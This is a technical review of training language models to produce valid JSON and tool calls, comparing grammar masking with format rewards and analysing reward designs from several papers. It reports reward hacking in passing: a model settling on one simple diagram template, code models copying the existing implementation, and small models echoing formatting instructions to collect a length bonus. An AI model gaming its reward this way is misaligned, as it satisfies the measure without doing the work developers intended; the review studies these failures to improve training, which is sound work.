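The size of the gains is less certain than it appears in the table. The researchers trained each configuration once and evaluated it on ten random test sets, so the error bars reflect variation between test sets but not between training runs. A second run could easily change the 1B model's 1-point gain on WoS, though it is unlikely to erase the 22.8-point gain on Gloss. A program generated the reference glosses from English text, so a high BLEU score on that task is little evidence of how well the model would communicate with signers.

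### What goes wrong with one reward

Either reward alone can push a model below its starting point. On CoNLL, an empty field is always valid and often probable. The 1B model trained on the direct reward alone left empty 23.7 percent of the fields that should have contained a name, compared with 8.6 percent for the frozen model. Training on the reverse reward alone reduced this to 2.1 percent, but the F1 score was 54.8, lower than the 59.7 with the direct reward. The researchers suspect that the model filled in fields that should have stayed empty or entered the wrong names. A mixture with $\lambda = 0.25$ reached an F1 score of 62.5.

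Gloss had a similar trade-off. The vocabulary includes a generic gloss, X, which carries almost no information. The researchers counted X and the typical trap tokens in 2,000 outputs of the 1B model:

| Reward | X | THERE-DESC | THEREFORE-DESC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct only | 115 | 33 | 7 |
| Both | 79 | 67 | 18 |
| Reverse only | 51 | 140 | 36 |

The sentence with the THEREFORE-DESC trap shows why neither reward is enough on its own. Greedy decoding of the frozen model fell into the trap twice but got most of the other glosses right and scored 57 BLEU. Beam search avoided the trap but replaced three content words with X and scored only 11 BLEU. The frozen model still gave the beam search output an average log-probability of −1.02, close to the reference translation's −0.98, while the reverse reward ranked it last by a wide margin. The model trained on both rewards scored 80 BLEU.

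The best mixture differs between tasks, and choosing it requires labelled examples, which the method is meant to avoid. But the fixed default of 0.5 never scored below the frozen model. During training, widening the beam search that supplies the fourth candidate lowered the 1B model's Gloss score from 57.0 at width 3 to 47.0 at width 10. Sampling six or nine outputs instead of three changed little.

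### Training compared with search and sampling

GrammarRL moves computation from each use of the model to a single training phase. To test whether this is worthwhile, the researchers compared it with importance sampling and sequential Monte Carlo, which correct the mask's distortion by weighting several outputs. Both methods used ten samples from the frozen 1B model. The importance sampler also used the reverse likelihood in its weights, and the sequential sampler used handwritten checks, such as whether each extracted name occurs in the sentence.

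| Method (1B model) | Generation compute | Gloss | WoS | CoNLL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen, greedy | 1× | 33.9 | 38.8 | 43.4 |
| Frozen, beam search | about 3× | 38.0 | 38.6 | 58.6 |
| Ten samples, best reverse likelihood | about 10× | 34.6 | 43.0 | 48.8 |
| Importance sampling | about 10× | 30.2 | 44.2 | 51.1 |
| Sequential Monte Carlo | about 10× | 23.6 | not tested | 57.8 |
| GrammarRL, $\lambda = 0.5$ | 1× | 55.4 | 40.0 | 57.7 |
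| GrammarRL, best $\lambda$ for each task | 1× | 55.9 | 41.5 | 62.1 |

On Gloss, training beat every other method by a wide margin. On WoS, the methods that applied the reverse likelihood directly to each answer did better, because a long abstract gives that likelihood a lot of text for separating good labels from bad ones. The results in the last row are somewhat optimistic, since the researchers chose $\lambda$ using the same test protocol. The comparison also covers only two test sets and one small model, so results may differ for models whose own distribution is better.

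Each new grammar also requires a new training run, whereas a sampler only needs the grammar itself. This is acceptable for a fixed set of labels but less so for tool calls, where developers often add tools and change schemas. The researchers suggest using the trained model as the starting point for a sampler, which would then need fewer samples.

### Validity without the grammar

All the scores above come from outputs that the grammar kept valid. GrammarRL lists the mask as active in training and testing, and neither its main experiments nor its appendices include a test with the mask off. The results show that reinforcement learning can improve the content of masked outputs, but not whether the trained models write valid JSON more or less often than the frozen ones when the mask is off.

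There is some reason to expect unaided validity to improve. A model that has learned to begin with "EU" instead of "THE" reaches fewer positions where the mask must block its preferred token. The product of the valid masses along its outputs, whose average equals the unaided validity, should therefore rise even if the model has learned nothing else about the format. The direct reward encourages the model to begin with "EU". The reverse reward alone may do the opposite, since it produced four times as many THERE-DESC traps as the direct reward.

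The pressure on blocked tokens themselves is weaker. When all candidates begin with the same tokens, such as the opening brace and first field name in WoS, the advantage terms for those tokens cancel, as they do in GRPO, leaving the drift penalty.

The researchers could have tracked unaided validity throughout training by averaging the correcting weights of the three random samples, leaving out the beam-search candidate.

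### How the drift penalty acts on blocked tokens

A drift penalty should keep the trained model close to the frozen one. In the loss above, however, $\log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i \mid x)$ does not depend on the trained parameters, so its gradient is zero. The remaining term, $\beta \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x)$, lowers the probability of every candidate regardless of how far the model has moved. This is the same as subtracting $\beta$ from each advantage, so the advantages of 1.33, 0, 0 and −1.33 become 1.31, −0.02, −0.02 and −1.35.

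*A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) shows that the gradient of this penalty averages to zero over the model's own outputs. When a model samples without a mask, the penalty therefore adds noise but neither restrains drift nor causes it. In the paper's experiments on mathematics problems, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which is also GrammarRL's 8B model, trained unstably with three of the four coefficients tested. The smallest was 0.05, more than twice GrammarRL's 0.02, and the published GrammarRL results show no collapse.

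The average no longer holds under masked sampling. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) notes that the gradient of this penalty is biased when the samples come from another distribution and the update does not reweight them. For a grammar mask, a short calculation, original to this report, gives the direction of the bias.

Take the blocked token `null` after the prefix `{"city":`, with an unmasked probability of 0.10. Whenever the sampler draws some other token, the penalty raises the logit of `null` by $0.02 \times 0.10 = 0.002$, for a step size of 1. Whenever it draws `null`, the penalty lowers that logit by $0.02 \times 0.90 = 0.018$. Without a mask, the first case occurs 90 percent of the time and the second 10 percent, so the average change is

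$$0.9 \times 0.002 - 0.1 \times 0.018 = 0$$

With a mask, the sampler never draws `null`, and only the upward pushes remain. In general, each candidate that passes through a prefix $s$ contributes a push of

$$+\beta\, p(b \mid s)$$

to the logit of a blocked token $b$, before the loss averages over the candidates. This holds whichever allowed token the candidate continues with, so it applies to the beam-search candidate as well. Averaged over masked samples at that prefix, the penalty's update is $-\beta\,\nabla \log Z$, which lowers the valid mass. In the example, where the valid mass is 0.70, one step of size 1 would reduce it to about 0.698.

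Importance weights would not fix this. They can change how much each valid output counts, but a masked sampler produces no invalid outputs to weight, so training would still lack the updates that lower the probability of blocked tokens.

The penalty's upward push on blocked tokens is small, because scaling by $\sigma$ keeps typical advantages not far from 1, and $\beta$ is a few percent of that. At steps where the valid mass is already close to 1, blocked tokens also have almost no probability to amplify. The gains from avoiding traps could easily be larger than this effect. But the rewards push blocked tokens up or down depending on the candidate, while the penalty always pushes them up, so its effect may accumulate over 1,000 steps.

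This analysis assumes the loss is implemented as printed. The appendix on training settings gives the coefficient and no other form of the penalty, but the code could differ. Shah and colleagues found that placing the same log-ratio in the reward was stable. Doing so here would remove the bias at shared prefixes if the penalty were added to the reward before the leave-one-out baseline is computed, because the penalties would then sum to zero along with the advantages.

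The penalty that GRPO puts into its loss would behave better still. For each token it uses $\rho - 1 - \log \rho$, where $\rho$ is the frozen model's probability divided by the trained model's. Continuing the same calculation with unmasked probabilities and masked samples, the average push on a blocked token is

$$\beta\, p(b \mid s)\left(1 - \frac{Z_{\text{ref}}}{Z}\right)$$

where $Z_{\text{ref}}$ and $Z$ are the valid masses of the frozen and the trained model. If training has lowered the valid mass from 0.70 to 0.50, the bracket equals −0.4 and the penalty pushes blocked tokens back down. If training has raised it above 0.70, the penalty pushes them up, so the valid mass stays near the frozen model's. The penalty printed in *GrammarRL* has no such balance point and keeps raising blocked tokens wherever the valid mass is below 1.

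## Rewarding valid JSON instead of enforcing it

A format reward lets a model learn from its own format errors. The model samples without a grammar mask during training, and a program checks whether each finished rollout parses and matches the schema. Researchers who use format rewards usually also test the trained model without a mask, which directly measures how often it produces valid output unaided.

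### Binary, graded and gated rewards

A binary format reward pays a fixed amount for acceptable output and nothing for anything else. *Beyond Inference-Time Search* (2026), which trains models to write solver programs, requires exactly one block of reasoning and one block of code, in the right order:

$$R_{\text{format}} = \mathbf{1}[\text{one reasoning block}] \cdot \mathbf{1}[\text{one code block}] \cdot \mathbf{1}[\text{correct order}]$$

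Each factor is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise, so a single failure removes the whole reward. The model earns a further 0.1 if the program it wrote returns a JSON object with a field named `selection`. This check is deliberately loose because another part of the reward counts violations of the problem's constraints.

A graded reward gives partial credit. *A Graph-Based Reinforcement Learning Framework for Structured Drift Diagnosis and Recovery* (2026) gives one bonus for valid JSON and another for the right field names. If the names don't match exactly, the second bonus depends on the Jaccard similarity between the two sets of names, which is the number of names they share divided by the number of distinct names across both. Suppose a schema requires `city`, `date` and `unit`, and the model writes `city`, `date` and `units`. Two of the four distinct names match, so the similarity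 is 0.5. *Think Inside the JSON* (2025) instead compares the output with a reference object. Its reward combines the fraction of matching fields and values with the similarity in length, and it adds a separate binary reward for the tags around the reasoning and the answer.

Developers also have to decide how format and content combine. Let $F$ be 1 if the output parses and 0 otherwise, and let $C$ be a content score between 0 and 1. The two can be added or multiplied:

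$$R_{\text{added}} = F + C, \qquad R_{\text{gated}} = F \times C$$

*What Broke & Why* (2026), a set of practical lessons from reinforcement learning, recommends multiplying the format reward by the correctness reward. In its example, a model had earned format points while getting the problems wrong. When the rewards are multiplied, a well-formatted wrong answer scores as badly as a malformed one.

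*SO-Bench* (2025) uses a softer gate for models that extract structured data from images. The reward for parseable output is the share of correct fields, multiplied by 1.0 if the output fits the schema and by 0.8 if it does not. An output that breaks the schema can therefore score higher than one that fits it. For example, an output with every field correct plus one forbidden extra field scores 0.8, while a compliant output with three of four fields correct scores 0.75. In the paper's experiments, reinforcement learning on a 3-billion-parameter model worked less well than supervised training on stronger models' outputs. The researchers suspect that the small model's own samples were too weak to learn from.

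### When valid outputs are rare

Suppose that 2 percent of a model's unmasked outputs are valid. The probability that a group of eight rollouts contains at least one valid output is

$$1 - 0.98^8 \approx 0.15$$

In the other 85 percent of groups, every rollout fails, so a reward for validity alone teaches the model nothing. A group teaches something about validity only when it contains both kinds of output:

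| Unaided validity | Groups of eight with both valid and invalid outputs |
|---|---|
| 2% | 15% |
| 10% | 57% |
| 50% | 99% |
| 90% | 57% |
| 98% | 15% |
| 99.9% | 0.8% |

The signal becomes rare again when nearly all outputs are valid, because most groups then contain no errors. Larger groups make the signal more common at both low and high validity. If 2 percent of outputs are valid, 73 percent of groups with 64 rollouts per prompt contain at least one valid output.

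A gate that withholds all reward from invalid outputs makes early training harder. If 2 percent of outputs are valid and 30 percent of those are also correct, only 0.6 percent of rollouts earn any reward, and about 5 percent of groups of eight contain a rewarded rollout. A small separate reward for format can help early in training, and the developer can reduce it later. *Beyond Inference-Time Search* reduces part of its reward in this way. *Monitorable Chart Reasoning Agents via Verifiable Process Rewards* (2026), in which a model reconstructs the data table behind a chart, adds 0.5 to the reward when the parsed JSON contains `columns` and `rows`. Many developers begin with supervised fine-tuning on examples of the format, which raises the share of valid outputs before reinforcement learning starts.

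A mask solves the starting problem by making all eight rollouts valid, but it also removes the difference between valid and invalid rollouts that a format reward depends on.

One way to keep the contrast would be to mask only some of the rollouts in each group. The following calculation is original to this text. When the advantages sum to zero, the total push on the logit of a token $b$ at a shared prefix is

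$$\sum_i A_i\left(\mathbf{1}[v_i = b] - p(b)\right) = \sum_{i:\, v_i = b} A_i$$

where $v_i$ is the token that rollout $i$ drew. Only rollouts that drew $b$ count. If four masked rollouts are valid and four unmasked ones are not, their GRPO advantages are 1 and −1. Each unmasked rollout that drew the blocked token `null` then contributes −1 to the push on its logit. In a group of eight unmasked failures, the push would be zero. The masked rollouts would still contain tokens that the model rarely produces by itself, with the clipping problems this causes, so the idea needs an experiment.

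A format reward can still be somewhat useful under a full mask. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) trains models to state how confident they are in an answer. For Qwen 3 4B, the setup includes both a format enforcer, which guides the output towards valid JSON, and a format reward. The appendix describes the two together, so the enforcer was presumably active during training. The reward can still vary because the token limit may cut off an output before it is complete.

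The same training code repairs broken JSON before grading it. It ignores text outside the outermost brackets, escapes stray quotation marks and passes the rest to a repair program. Errors fixed this way apparently don't lower the model's reward, so training doesn't directly discourage them. A strict parser in a finished product would reject the same outputs.

### Partial credit on complex schemas

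Lu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Generate Structured Output with Schema Reinforcement Learning*, tested whether reinforcement learning can teach models to follow schemas much harder than the one for a weather tool. They collected 108,528 schema files from GitHub and a public schema store. After removing those with broken links or invalid syntax, they had 36,960 for training and 3,746 for testing. Small models often fail to write valid JSON, even without the harder requirements of a schema. In a sample of these tests, Llama 3.2 3B's output failed to parse 23 percent of the time.

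Supervised training needs valid outputs to imitate, and Lu and colleagues could not produce enough of them for the complex schemas, either with automatic generators or by prompting models. Reinforcement learning needs only the schema and a program that checks the result. Their validator gives partial credit equal to the share of output tokens that are correct. If the text stops parsing, the validator splits it there and pads the break so it can also check what follows. A reward model trained at the same time gives a second score. RLOO's leave-one-out baseline turns both scores into advantages, and the policy update uses PPO's clipped ratio.

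The model also learns to explain each field in a comment before filling it in, using JSON5, an extension of JSON that permits comments. The validator ignores the comments, so output that counts as valid in this experiment may still need them removed before a strict JSON parser will accept it.

The test has three parts. Complex schemas require any output that fits the schema. Custom formats add instructions written in ordinary language, such as a rule for a strong password. The escaping task requires the model to insert a string full of quotation marks and backslashes without breaking the JSON. These are percentages of correct outputs with greedy decoding and no mask:

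| Model | Complex schemas | Custom formats | Escaping | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 64.3 | 33.1 | 12.0 | 36.5 |
| After supervised tuning | 74.6 | 46.6 | 60.6 | 60.6 |
| After schema reinforcement learning | 90.5 | 78.7 | 69.9 | 79.7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 49.8 | 27.3 | 8.4 | 28.5 |
| After supervised tuning | 71.7 | 45.5 | 52.2 | 56.5 |
| After schema reinforcement learning | 82.3 | 66.1 | 69.1 | 72.5 |

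The complex-schema column is the closest measure of how often the models produce valid output without a mask, because the other tasks also require particular content. On complex schemas, reinforcement learning raised the 8B model's score from 64.3 to 90.5 percent. Both models learned to follow schemas without a mask and did better than their supervised counterparts, though reinforcement learning and supervised training used different data.

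Partial credit was not the main reason for the improvement. Lu and colleagues trained the 3B model on 10,000 samples with a check of the final result alone, then added one component at a time to that setup:

| Training of Llama 3.2 3B | Average on schema tasks (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 28.5 |
| Check of the final result | 31.2 |
| Same check, with structural comments | 44.9 |
| Same check, with partial credit | 35.6 |

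The comments added 13.7 points and partial credit added 4.4. The model already produced correct output for more than a quarter of the tasks, so many of its groups would have contained both successes and failures even with a binary reward. Partial credit should matter more for a model that almost never succeeds.

It also penalizes nearly valid outputs too weakly near the end of training. If three of four rollouts are valid and the fourth, missing only its closing brace, scores 0.9, the fourth's advantage with a leave-one-out baseline is −0.1, compared with −1 under a binary reward. The penalty is a tenth as strong, even though a parser can't use the output. GRPO would remove this difference, because dividing by the standard deviation gives the same advantages in both cases.

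In the same paper's comparison with XGrammar, training scored far higher than masking, but most of the masked requests ended in an error because XGrammar did not support the schema. The untrained 8B model averaged 7.7 percent on the schema tasks with XGrammar's mask and 35.4 percent without a mask in this comparison. These results reflect XGrammar's limited coverage at the time, so they don't measure how well masked decoding works on schemas that the engine accepts.

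### Removing one reward at a time

In *RL-Struct*, Hu and Wu (2025) trained a 4-billion-parameter model to write recipes as nested JSON. They used GRPO with five reward terms, including separate ones for valid JSON, required fields, format and correct content. The trained model produced valid JSON 92.1 percent of the time.

They then repeated the training without some of these rewards:

| Rewards | Valid JSON (%) | Structural accuracy (%) |
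|---|---|---|
| All | 92.1 | 89.7 |
| Without the validity reward | 68.3 | 85.2 |
| Without the structure reward | 90.5 | 45.6 |
| Without the format reward | 88.2 | 87.1 |

Each reward mainly affected what it measured. Without the structure reward, the model still wrote valid JSON but left out required fields, such as the recipe's steps. Without the validity reward, almost a third of the outputs failed to parse, although the other rewards also encouraged the right structure.

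Without the validity reward, structural accuracy in the table is 85.2 percent, but only 68.3 percent of outputs are valid JSON. An output that does not parse cannot fit a schema, so structural accuracy cannot be the share of all outputs that fit the schema. It may count field names found in the text, or cover only the outputs that parse.

The reward for valid JSON rose quickly in the first 100 steps, and the reward for correct content rose mostly between steps 100 and 250. This order makes sense for a model that can already write JSON, because the syntax is the same for every recipe while the correct content depends on the prompt.

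Hu and Wu argue that learning the format is better than enforcing it because constrained decoding is slow. In their test, Outlines, a constrained-decoding library, produced nearly perfect structure but took about six times as long. The slowdown depends heavily on the software. Dang and colleagues timed a mask that barely slowed generation, and with one that fast, speed is a weak reason to accept an 8 percent error rate.

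### Learned and enforced validity in process models

*Improving LLM-Generated Process Model Quality Through Reinforcement Learning* (Rombach, Lauer and Mehdiyev, 2026) gives the clearest measurements of how often models produce valid output unaided, before and after reinforcement learning. The language models read a description of a business process, such as handling an order, and write a diagram of it in a compact JSON format. A program then translates the JSON into BPMN, a standard notation for such diagrams. An output is valid if it parses, translates into BPMN that fits the official schema, and contains at least two elements such as tasks or events.

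A valid output receives the weighted average of three scores between 0 and 1. Syntactic quality measures how well the diagram follows 16 BPMN rules, pragmatic quality measures how easy it is to read, and semantic quality measures its similarity to a reference diagram. An invalid output receives a fixed reward of −1 or 0. The reward is gated, meaning that content counts only if the output passes every validity check.

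Rombach and colleagues used 1,552 training examples and four rollouts per prompt. Their algorithm, Group Sequence Policy Optimization (GSPO), computes advantages like GRPO but uses one probability ratio for the whole output. They applied it to Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 14B, either after supervised fine-tuning on the same examples or directly to the general-purpose models. The table shows how many of 105 test outputs were valid without a grammar:

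| Reward | Llama, tuned first | Llama, direct | Qwen, tuned first | Qwen, direct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 36 | – | 78 | – |
| Equal weights, penalty −1 | 102 | 88 | 101 | 94 |
| Same reward, separate code | 101 | 39 | 101 | 87 |
| Equal weights, no penalty | 99 | 76 | 104 | 97 |
| Triple weight on syntactic quality | 82 | 26 | 99 | 90 |
| Triple weight on pragmatic quality | 82 | 83 | 102 | 88 |
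| Triple weight on semantic quality | 38 | 93 | 92 | 96 |

After supervised tuning alone, 34 percent of Llama's outputs were valid. Reinforcement learning with equal weights raised this to between 94 and 97 percent in three runs. Qwen's rate rose from 74 percent to between 96 and 99 percent. Both models had already trained on examples of the format, so learning from their own errors improved validity beyond what imitation had achieved.

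The runs with unequal weights are harder to interpret. With triple weight on semantic quality, Llama produced only 38 valid outputs, almost the same as before reinforcement learning. Rombach and colleagues conclude that emphasizing one score destabilizes training. But they ran each setting only once, and results can differ greatly between runs. The two rows with equal weights and a penalty use mathematically identical rewards, implemented in separate code, yet Llama without prior tuning produced 88 valid outputs in one and 39 in the other. From the same starting point, the run with semantic weighting produced 93, the best result in that column. The 38 may therefore reflect an unlucky run more than the weighting. Either way, that run had the full penalty of −1 for invalid output, so a penalty does not guarantee that the model learns the format.

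The size of the penalty had little effect on validity, with 102 and 99 valid outputs for the tuned Llama and 101 and 104 for the tuned Qwen. Rombach and colleagues suggest that supervised tuning had already solved the validity problem for Llama, which contradicts their own count of 36 out of 105. A better explanation is that GSPO rescales the rewards in each group. Suppose three valid outputs score 0.85, 0.80 and 0.75 and a fourth is invalid:

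| Reward for invalid output | Advantage of best valid output | Advantage of worst valid output | Advantage of invalid output |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.64 | 0.51 | −1.73 |
| 0 | 0.72 | 0.43 | −1.72 |

The push against the invalid output is almost the same with or without the penalty. The penalty's main effect is to shrink the gap between the best and worst valid outputs from 0.29 to 0.13. Under this kind of rescaling, a larger penalty mostly weakens the training signal for quality.

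These experiments also include a grammar, but it was never active in training. The methods section states that it was "applied exclusively at inference time" and did not alter the learned policy. The experimental plan is less clear, because it counts grammar on and off among 48 "RL-trained configurations", as if half the models had trained under a mask. However, two models, two starting points and six rewards make only 24 trained models, and decoding each of them with and without the grammar gives the 48 configurations. The experiment therefore belongs to the cases where a model learns from its own format errors.

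Rombach and colleagues describe only in words how decoding with the grammar compared with decoding without it. The grammar had no clear effect on the tuned models trained with equal weights, and it modestly increased validity for weaker models. The best Llama model had hardly any room to improve, since only 3 of its 105 outputs were invalid without the grammar.

The modest gains for the weaker models are more informative. The grammar guarantees well-formed JSON with the expected top-level fields, but it can't prevent errors such as a connection that BPMN does not allow between two tasks. If it fixed only a few outputs from models with dozens of failures, most of those failures were probably errors that the grammar can't prevent. A validity reward can cover any rule that a program can check on the finished output, including rules that are impractical to express in a grammar. The paper gives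 no count for the supervised model with the grammar on, which would show how much of Llama's rise from 36 to 102 the grammar could have achieved without reinforcement learning.

### Valid outputs with poor content

The run with the most valid outputs, 104 of 105, produced poor diagrams. In this run, Qwen was trained without a penalty after supervised tuning, and it learned one simple template that it applied to almost every process. Its diagrams met about 12 of the 16 syntactic rules, with a standard deviation of 0.002 in the syntactic score. They scored 0.964 for readability because they were small.

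Rombach and colleagues compare this to reward hacking, in which a model earns a high reward without doing what the developer wanted. The template did not earn the highest reward, though. With invalid outputs counted as zero, the three reported quality scores average 0.75 for the template and 0.76 for the model trained with the penalty, up from 0.56 before reinforcement learning. Among valid outputs, average quality was 0.76 before training and 0.75 with the template, so the whole gain came from validity. Once all four rollouts use the same structure, their syntactic and pragmatic scores are nearly equal and provide little information about how to improve it. The penalty may have helped Qwen avoid this by giving less weight to small differences in quality early on, but a single run for each setting can't confirm it.

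Rare successes make such shortcuts more likely. In a group of eight with one valid output, GRPO gives that output an advantage of 2.65 and the others −0.38 each. If the schema has no required fields and the one valid output is an empty object, the update strongly reinforces empty objects. *Kevin* (2025), which trains models to write fast code for graphics processors, describes the same mechanism. When a small model failed to write working code, attempts that copied or wrapped the existing implementation were probably the only ones with a positive reward, and normalizing the advantages reinforced them disproportionately. The developers switched to a stronger model and later gave a reward of 0 to any answer that used the forbidden library functions.

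A format reward also doesn't distinguish useful text from filler. *A Graph-Based Reinforcement Learning Framework for Structured Drift Diagnosis and Recovery* therefore adds a language model judge instructed to ignore formatting and score only whether the content fits the prompt. Another option is to check for specific tricks. *Reward Hacking Mitigation using Verifiable Composite Rewards* (2025) targets medical answers that ignore the required structure or give the answer before the reasoning is complete. Its combined reward made both problems less frequent in two models with about 3 billion parameters, though the samples were small.

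Other rewards can also undermine the format. In *Monitorable Chart Reasoning Agents via Verifiable Process Rewards*, a bonus for longer reasoning led some small models to produce text resembling the prompt's formatting instructions. This text still earned the maximum length reward. Without countermeasures, training could collapse permanently, so the developers increased the length target gradually.

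### Rewards that overlook the format

If the reward depends only on content, a model can lose a format it could already produce. *RLAR* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on several tasks with different answer formats. GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, required four hash signs before the answer, while a harder math benchmark required the answer inside `\boxed{}`. Three versions of the model were trained with reward models (neural networks that score answers) that did not distinguish between the two formats. All three learned to use the box everywhere and scored 0.00 on GSM8K.

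The model scored zero because its answers were in a format that the test did not accept, so the score does not show that its arithmetic was wrong. The reward models had not trained the policy to keep the two formats separate, and it defaulted to the one it used more generally. A model trained with a mixture that included programmatic checks kept the correct format on every benchmark. Masked training has the same problem, since format errors can't lower the reward there either.

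Hu and Wu saw a milder version of this when they removed only the validity reward, and almost a third of the outputs failed to parse. A developer who wants a model to produce valid JSON reliably without enforcement should reward validity explicitly rather than assume it will follow from related goals.

### Schemas that the model has not seen

A model that has learned one format thoroughly may still fail on another. Lu and colleagues offer the best evidence that learning transfers, because they tested on schemas separate from the 36,960 used in training. Schemas from GitHub can be close copies of one another, so the test may be easier than one using truly new schemas. But the collection is varied enough that memorization alone is unlikely to explain a 26-point gain.

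They also tested the models on live tasks from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, which asks a model to choose a tool and fill in its arguments. The 8B model scored 70.1 after reinforcement learning and 52.7 after supervised tuning. Most of that lead came from recognizing when no tool was suitable, and the two versions tied at 72.1 on the simplest calls. The 3B model did worse with reinforcement learning, scoring 57.0 compared with 64.1 after supervised tuning. The supervised models had trained directly on about 50,000 examples of tool use. Learning to satisfy schemas in general helped with tool calls but did not reliably replace that training.

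Hu and Wu report 85.4 percent structural accuracy on mathematics answers in JSON and 91.2 percent on tool use, and describe this as transfer to unseen schemas. This contradicts their limitations section, where they write that the method needs fine-tuning for each schema and that the trained model requires "retraining or adaptation" for unseen structures. The high scores may therefore come from models trained separately for each task.

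## Tool calls: rewarded formats, enforced schemas and suppressed calls

A tool call combines four decisions. The model decides whether to call a tool at all, which tool to use, which arguments to pass and how to write the call. A mask can enforce the writing almost completely, but it has only limited control over the rest:

| Decision | Possible error in the weather example | What a mask can do |
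|---|---|---|
| Whether to call | The model guesses the weather without looking it up | Force a call or forbid one, whichever is right |
| Which tool | The model picks a currency converter | Limit the name to the tools on offer |
| Which arguments | The model asks about San Diego | Require a field named `city` that holds a string |
| How to write the call | The closing brace is missing | Prevent the error |

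A model trained with the mask on gets no direct feedback on errors in writing the call. How much that matters depends on how many such errors it makes.

### How much syntax is left to learn

Xia, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ToolSpec*, counted how often the tool calls of four instruction-tuned models parse as JSON. They also measured accuracy on the same two benchmarks, API-Bank and ToolAlpaca. All figures are percentages:

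| Model | API-Bank, parses | API-Bank, accuracy | ToolAlpaca, parses | ToolAlpaca, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 100.0 | 59.3 | 100.0 | 48.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 99.5 | 50.1 | 93.4 | 41.7 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 99.7 | 54.6 | 100.0 | 58.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 100.0 | 54.9 | 100.0 | 58.9 |

Xia and colleagues report parsing rates over 99 percent for both model families, which is true of every result except Llama 3.2 3B on ToolAlpaca. They call this schema adherence, although parsing does not test whether a call fits the schema. Broken JSON explains very little of the low accuracy, so a mask that guaranteed valid JSON would have left most of the errors in place.

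Xia and colleagues' speculative decoding method gives further evidence that these models have learned the syntax. It drafts the fixed parts of a call, such as the field names and punctuation, from the schema, and the model can reject the draft. With Llama 3.1 8B on API-Bank, the first two rounds of drafting and checking, which cover the tool's name and the first argument's name, produced an average of 19.3 tokens. The model would evidently have generated most of this text without the draft.

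Results can be quite different with another prompt and test set. *Advancing SLM Tool-Use Capability using Reinforcement Learning* (Paprunia, Kharidia and Doshi, 2025) reports only 73.2 percent valid JSON for the same Llama 3.2 3B. A developer therefore needs to measure unaided validity on the product's own prompts before deciding that the format needs no training.

### Three ways to reward a call

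Paprunia and colleagues trained three small models with GRPO on 4,000 examples from xLAM, a public set of function-calling tasks. The models often wrote a correct call and then surrounded it with an explanation, which would break a program that expects only JSON. A mild penalty did not stop this, so the researchers gave such outputs no reward at all. With $n$ expected calls and $m$ predicted calls, the reward is

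$$R = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if there is extra text or invalid JSON} \\ 0.125 + c\left(0.375\,\dfrac{n_{\text{name}}}{n} + \dfrac{0.5}{n}\displaystyle\sum_i A_i\right) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

$n_{\text{name}}$ is the number of calls with the right tool name, and $A_i$ is the fraction of expected arguments the model got right in the $i$-th of these calls. The factor $c$ is 1 unless the model makes too many calls, in which case it is $n/m$. Valid JSON originally earned a reward of 0.5, but the models learned the syntax quickly, so the researchers lowered the reward to 0.125 and put more weight on the content.

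They tested the models on 1,000 further examples. The figures are percentages:

| Model | Valid JSON before | Valid JSON after | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 73 | 100 | 3.4 | 26.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 100 | 100 | 6.1 | 71.1 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 73.2 | 100 | 0.98 | 22.0 |

The Qwen 3B model improved by 65 points although its JSON was valid in every test before training. Some of this gain may still come from better formatting. Paprunia and colleagues saw extra text from all their models, so the perfect validity score suggests that the validity check allowed text around the JSON. The accuracy check may have been stricter.

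A mask that permits only JSON from the first token would have prevented the extra text. The rule that gives zero reward for such text would then never have applied, so the reward would not have directly trained the models to stop producing it.

Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *MATCH*, focus on a flaw in rewards that simply add up partial scores. If a model calls the wrong tool but fills in the right city, an additive reward still pays for the city. *MATCH* pays for arguments only if the tool name is right. Its total reward is

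$$R = \lambda R_{\text{format}} + R_{\text{tool}}$$

The format term is 1 if the response has the required tags and −1 if it does not, and $\lambda$ is a small constant. For a single call, the default tool term is

$$R_{\text{tool}} = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{wrong tool} \\ 0.4 & \text{right tool, wrong argument names} \\ 0.7 & \text{right tool and argument names, wrong values} \\ 1.0 & \text{everything right} \end{cases}$$

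If the task requires several calls, the program pairs each expected call with the best unused prediction for the same tool and averages the scores. A response with no call receives a fixed penalty.

Liu, Qian and colleagues (2026) use the simplest design in *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training*. For single requests, the reward is 1 if the model uses the required tags for its reasoning and its call, and the call exactly matches the reference. Otherwise the reward is 0. For longer conversations, they check only the call, not the tags. A call with broken syntax still gets 0, because it can't be parsed and matched to the reference.

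Applied to the weather question, with tags and JSON in order and the format term of *MATCH* left out, the three designs give these rewards:

| Output | Paprunia and colleagues | *MATCH* | Liu, Qian and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct call | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1 |
| Right tool, San Diego | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0 |
| Wrong tool, San Francisco | 0.125 | 0 | 0 |
| Correct call and an unnecessary second call | 0.56 | 1.0 | 0 |

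*MATCH* doesn't penalize unnecessary calls, so training with it doesn't directly discourage them. This could be a problem if each call costs money or changes something in the outside world.

### What the rewards achieved

*MATCH* combines its reward with a curriculum that changes as the model improves. In each round of training, it selects prompts near the current average difficulty and adds the hardest 30 percent of those above that range. Liu, Yin and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on 4,000 examples and tested it on API-Bank and version 3 of the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL). They compared it with ToolRL, an earlier method with an additive reward, and ToolSample, which selects prompts by fixed thresholds. These are accuracies in percent:

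| Training | API-Bank | BFCL |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62.48 | 41.97 |
| ToolRL | 64.32 | 57.73 |
| ToolSample | 64.99 | 60.25 |
| Additive reward with the new curriculum | 65.33 | 60.05 |
| Gated reward on all prompts | 66.67 | 59.62 |
| Gated reward with the new curriculum (*MATCH*) | 72.19 | 62.87 |

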